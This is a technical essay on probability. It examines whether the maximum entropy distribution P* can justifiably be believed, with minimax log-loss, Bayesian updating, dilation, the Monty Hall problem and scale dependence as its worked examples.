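Defenders of adopting P\* usually argue that it requires the fewest assumptions. Yu (2025), in *Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Conditioning Under Extended Space*, describes maximizing entropy as taking the least committed stance that fits the known information. The method also works well in physics. In the standard example, given in *Entropic Inference* (2012), we know only a system's average energy, and maximizing entropy gives the Boltzmann distribution, which describes thermal equilibrium.

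The principle also agrees with Bayesian conditioning when the evidence is an ordinary event. Suppose a forecaster starts with a distribution P₀ and learns that event A happened. For every P that gives A probability 1,

KL(P‖P₀) = KL(P‖P₀ given A) − ln P₀(A).

The last term is the same for every such P, so the P closest to P₀ is P₀ conditioned on A. *A resolution of the Borel-Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle* (2025) therefore treats Bayes' rule as a special case of the maximum entropy method wherever conditioning is unambiguous.

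In 1985 the philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed treating a known average as an event in a larger space of long sequences, since it isn't an event in the original outcome space. Suppose a forecaster regards all sequences of price changes as equally likely and then learns that the average change is 0.75. The sequences that remain are still equally likely, so their frequencies approach P\* as they get longer, as we saw earlier. Anyone who accepts this prior therefore has a Bayesian reason to believe P\*.

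The minimax argument doesn't need a prior, but it only gives a reason to announce P\*. When Γ is not convex, the minimax and maximum entropy principles can give different forecasts. Grünwald considers an event whose chance is either 0.1 or 0.95. The maximum entropy forecast is 0.1, because that distribution has the higher entropy. If the chance is really 0.95, forecasting 0.1 has an expected loss of 2.193. The minimax forecast is 0.5, and its loss is never more than 0.693.

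### Does minimax give too much weight to the worst case?

Critics of minimax object that a single far-fetched member of Γ can determine the forecast. Suppose ninety-nine of a hundred weather models give a 90% chance of rain and one gives 50%. If Γ contains every chance from 0.5 to 0.9, the minimax forecast is 0.5, and it would still be 0.5 if a thousand models gave 90%. Averaged over the hundred models, its expected loss is 0.693, while forecasting their mean of 0.896 would have an expected loss of only 0.334.

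The usual reply is that Γ does not rank its members. Counting models treats each one as equally credible, and a forecaster who has a reason to do that has information that Γ leaves out and should use a prior over the members. In *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern (2014) discuss a related proposal to replace the sharp boundaries of Γ with soft ones, which would amount to having a single distribution. They reply that sharp boundaries are sometimes natural, for example when the rules of a game make an event impossible. They also point out that the minimax solution often matches the Bayesian one for a maximum entropy prior, which few people consider pessimistic.

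This reply answers the charge that minimax ignores information, provided that Γ contains everything the forecaster knows. It doesn't show that P\* is the right belief, because a forecaster with no basis for ranking the members of Γ has no reason to find the highest-entropy member more credible than the rest. Minimizing worst-case regret uses the same Γ and, in the rain example with a range from 0.6 to 0.9, recommends 0.761 instead of 0.6. The choice between these forecasts depends on which losses the forecaster wants to avoid.

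### Learning an average

Another objection is that maximizing entropy conflicts with Bayesian updating. Suppose a forecaster knows nothing about a price and gives a fall, no change and a rise a probability of ⅓ each. They expect to learn the average change and then to adopt P\*. If the average is 0.5, the probability of no change drops to 0.268, and if it is 0.75 or −0.75, it drops to 0.174. In general, it becomes

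1/(1/r + 1 + r),

where r is the ratio between the probabilities of neighbouring outcomes. This is below ⅓ unless r = 1, which happens only if the average is 0.

If a forecaster updates by conditioning, their probability today must equal the average of the probabilities they might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is. The average can't be ⅓ if every possible value is at most ⅓ and some values with positive weight are lower. So the forecaster must already assign probability 1 to the average change being 0. Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony published a general version of this result in 1971. In 1986 the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld used it against Skyrms, arguing that maximum entropy agrees with conditioning only in a degenerate probability model.

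The physicist Arthur Hobson had already replied in 1972 that a prediction with probability 1 is only the best prediction from the available data and could still be wrong. Yu develops this reply. In Skyrms's space of sequences, almost all long sequences have an average close to 0, so the near-certainty comes from the prior. Any other way of enlarging the space also implies some distribution over future evidence. Yu concludes that the result is either harmless or a problem for every such method, and sees little reason to think concentration on a single value is worse than other constraints.

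The second part of that argument seems too quick, because we can compare priors by how well they forecast the evidence. Under Skyrms's prior, the probability that a hundred price changes average exactly 0.75 is about 1 in 10²², so the log-loss on this evidence is 51 nats. Under a uniform prior over all distributions on the three outcomes, every combination of counts is equally likely, and 13 of the 5,151 combinations have the right average, so the log-loss is only 6 nats.

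The second forecaster can also update by ordinary conditioning. On learning that the expected change is 0.75, they give the three outcomes probabilities of 0.0625, 0.125 and 0.8125, while P\* gives them 0.038, 0.174 and 0.788. If the expected change is 0, they raise the probability of no change to ½, which offsets the cases where they lower it. Both forecasters begin with ⅓ for each outcome on the next price change. So P\* is what one kind of Bayesian would believe, but that Bayesian began almost certain that the long-run average would be near 0.

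### Conditioning the forecast or choosing a new one

Minimax has an updating problem even when the evidence is an ordinary event. Suppose the chance of rain tomorrow is ⅔, and a barometer reads either high or low. The forecaster doesn't know how the reading relates to rain, so Γ contains every joint distribution of reading and weather in which the chance of rain is ⅔. In its highest-entropy member, the two readings are equally likely and independent of the weather, so conditioning on either one leaves the chance of rain at ⅔.

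Now suppose that the forecaster reads the barometer, conditions every member of Γ on the reading, and then looks for the minimax forecast. After a high reading, the chance of rain can now be anything from 0 to 1, depending on the member, so the minimax forecast is ½. The same happens after a low reading. This widening of the range is called dilation.

The new forecast of ½ is worse under every distribution in Γ. Its expected log-loss is always 0.693, while forecasting ⅔ after both readings has an expected log-loss of 0.637. A forecaster who plans to choose again after the reading would therefore do better not to look at it. Grünwald and Halpern use the same set of distributions with zero-one loss, where choosing again raises the expected loss from ⅓ to ½.

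They explain the conflict by distinguishing two games. In the first, an opponent chooses a member of Γ before anyone sees the barometer, and the best forecast is ⅔. In the second, the opponent chooses after seeing the reading, and the best forecast is ½. The forecaster does worse in the second game because the reading helps the opponent more than it helps the forecaster.

The conflict disappears if Γ is rectangular, meaning that it contains every combination of one member's probabilities for the readings with conditional probabilities from any members, possibly a different one for each reading. The worst cases for all readings can then occur together, so minimizing the worst case for each reading also minimizes the overall worst case. In the barometer example, Γ is not rectangular. One member makes rain certain after a high reading, and another makes it certain after a low reading. Combining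 these conditional probabilities would make rain certain overall, but the chance of rain must be ⅔.

This is a serious problem for the claim that we should believe P\*. Someone who believes a distribution can condition it on a reading in only one way. But someone who always adopts the P\* for their current Γ can move from ⅔ to ½ just by looking at an instrument they know nothing about. Grünwald and Dawid concede that their more general theory has the same incompatibility with Bayesian updating that Seidenfeld and Jos Uffink had pointed out for maximum entropy.

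### Monty Hall

The Monty Hall puzzle has the same structure. A car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors, and a contestant picks door 2. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 1 or door 3 and always reveals a goat. If the car is behind door 2, the host can open either of the other doors, and the contestant doesn't know how he chooses.

Suppose the host opens door 3. Simply ruling out that door leaves doors 1 and 2 with a probability of ½ each. But if the host opens door 3 with probability α when the car is behind door 2, the chance that it is there is now

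α/(1 + α),

which is between 0 and ½. A contestant who waits until this point to apply minimax will choose ½, the value in the range closest to an even chance. This is the same wrong answer that ruling out door 3 gave.

A contestant who chooses a strategy in advance will give the original door ⅓ and the other closed door ⅔. Since the original door hides the car in a third of all games, the expected log-loss is 0.637 for every α, compared with 0.693 for giving each door ½. The worst-case host is equally likely to open door 1 or door 3 when both are available, which makes ⅓ and ⅔ the correct conditional probabilities.

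*Robust Probability Updating* (van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues, 2015) solves the general problem. An outcome x occurs with known probability p(x), and someone then sends a message y, which is a set of outcomes that includes x. The forecaster doesn't know how the sender chooses between the possible messages. Ruling out the outcomes that are not in y gives the right answer if each message is equally likely to follow from every outcome it contains, a condition called coarsening at random. The condition fails in Monty Hall. If the contestant picks door 2, the host must open door 3 when the car is behind door 1, and door 1 when the car is behind door 3. Coarsening at random would then require him to open both doors whenever the car is behind door 2, but he opens only one. Grünwald and Halpern's *Updating Probabilities* shows that the condition holds rather infrequently, and that there are very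 simple settings where minimizing divergence from the prior essentially never gives the right result.

For log-loss, a sender's strategy is a worst case exactly when there is a number q(x) for each outcome such that

- P(x given y) = q(x) for every message y that the sender uses and every outcome x in y;
- the numbers q(x) for the outcomes in any possible message add up to at most 1.

Van Ommen and colleagues call this reverse coarsening at random, because it swaps the roles of outcomes and messages. In Monty Hall, q is ⅔ for door 1, ⅓ for door 2 and ⅔ for door 3.

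We can show that the condition is sufficient by using the fact that log-loss is local. Suppose that after every message the forecaster gives each outcome x in it a probability of at least q(x), which the second part of the condition allows. The loss when x occurs is then at most −ln q(x), whichever message the sender chose. So the expected loss is never above

−Σ p(x) ln q(x).

If the sender uses the strategy in the condition, the forecaster's probabilities are the true conditional probabilities, so no other forecast has a lower expected log-loss. The two strategies therefore form a saddle point.

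The worst-case strategy doesn't always determine the whole forecast. Van Ommen (2015) gives an example in *Better predictions when models are wrong or underspecified* with three doors whose probabilities are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The host may leave any two doors closed as long as one of them hides the car. The numbers q are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4, and the worst-case host never leaves doors 1 and 3 closed. If a host does leave them closed, the forecaster may give door 1 any probability from 0.4 to 0.6. Strict propriety doesn't determine the forecast here, because the worst-case distribution gives this message zero probability.

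### The choice of scale

On a continuous outcome space, P\* also depends on how we measure the outcome. Suppose a 60-kilometre journey takes between one and two hours, and the forecaster knows nothing else. If they forecast the time, the minimax density is uniform from 1 to 2 hours, so the chance that the journey takes at most an hour and a half is ½. If they forecast the average speed, the minimax density is uniform from 30 to 60 kilometres per hour. A journey of at most an hour and a half has an average speed of at least 40 kilometres per hour, so the chance of the same event is ⅔.

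The reason is that log-loss depends on a base measure, the standard of size that we use to define a density. If v is the speed, then

loss for time = loss for speed − ln(v²/60).

The extra term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the best forecast for a known distribution is the same on both scales. But the term's average differs from one distribution to another, so it changes which distribution is the worst case. Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit avoids this problem because it only adds a constant to the loss, and using regret avoids it because the extra term cancels. In this example, however, regret can't be used to choose between forecasts, because every forecast has infinite worst-case regret when Γ contains every density on an interval.

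Finite outcome spaces have a similar problem. In the urn with thirty red marbles out of ninety, P\* gives blue a probability of ⅓. If we distinguish light yellow from dark yellow, P\* gives blue 2/9, although we have learned nothing about the marbles. The probability of red is ⅓ either way, because every distribution in Γ gives red that probability.

Grünwald replies that the dependence does no harm when the problem has a natural base measure, such as a die's six faces or the posted odds in a betting game. If we change the description of the outcomes and adjust the measure to match, P\* gives the same answers as before. When no measure is available, Grünwald suggests spreading it evenly over the values of the quantity whose average we know. Predictions about anything this quantity determines then no longer depend on the description. For other predictions, Grünwald advises against using maximum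 entropy. In the urn, the known quantity determines only whether a marble is red, so this advice rules out using P\* to predict blue.

### Using P\* for other decisions

A forecast that is safe under log-loss can be risky to act on. Suppose the expected price change is 0.75, and someone can sell insurance that pays 1 if the price falls, for a premium of 0.05. Under P\*, the chance of a fall is 0.038, so the sale has an expected profit of 0.012. But the true chance could be as high as 0.125, for an expected loss of 0.075, so the minimax choice is not to sell. Each loss function has its own worst-case distribution, as we saw with the Brier score, so someone who knows the decision in advance should use the entropy defined by that decision's loss function.

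Some guarantees carry over to other decisions. When Γ fixes an average, P\* gives the correct expected value for any payoff that is linear in the averaged quantity. In the price example, the expected payoff of a contract that pays the price change itself is correct under P\*.

We can also limit the error when the true distribution P has nearly the highest entropy. If a decision's losses all lie between 0 and 1, its expected losses under P and P\* differ by at most the total variation distance between them. By the earlier bounds, this is at most

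√((H(P\*) − H(P))/2).

If the true entropy is within 0.02 of the maximum, the error is therefore at most 0.1. But the forecaster usually doesn't know the true entropy. In the price example, it can be as low as 0.377, and the error bound is then 0.346.

For problems like Monty Hall, van Ommen and colleagues show more strongly that if every message contains exactly two outcomes, the optimal strategies are those that satisfy reverse coarsening at random, for a wide range of losses that treat all outcomes alike. This also holds for some larger families of messages known as matroids, such as all sets of a given size. The updated probabilities then don't depend on the decision, and van Ommen and colleagues suggest that a cautious person may regard them as what an experimenter should believe. For repeated betting with reinvested winnings, the updated probabilities are also the same whatever the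 odds, because the odds add a fixed amount to the loss for each outcome, and the average of these amounts is constant since the outcomes' probabilities are known.

This is better support for believing P\* than the general minimax theorem provides, but it applies only when the forecaster knows the outcome probabilities and is uncertain just about how the sender selects messages. It can also fail if the messages have a different structure. Van Ommen splits one of the Monty Hall doors into two, so that one message contains three outcomes, and finds that log-loss and the Brier score then give different answers.

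### Quoting P\*

A forecaster who quotes P\* for the price can say that, if the expected change is 0.75, the forecast's expected log-loss will be 0.616 and no other forecast guarantees a lower one. This doesn't justify saying that the chance of a fall is 3.8%, or that selling insurance at 5% is profitable.

Forecasters should state Γ and the loss function along with the forecast, and for a continuous quantity they should also state the scale. If the forecast followed some evidence, the reader also needs to know whether the forecaster fixed a strategy before seeing it or chose again afterwards, since in the barometer example this is the difference between ⅔ and ½. Anyone who needs the chance of a fall should get the range from 0 to 12.5%, because P\* does not narrow it.
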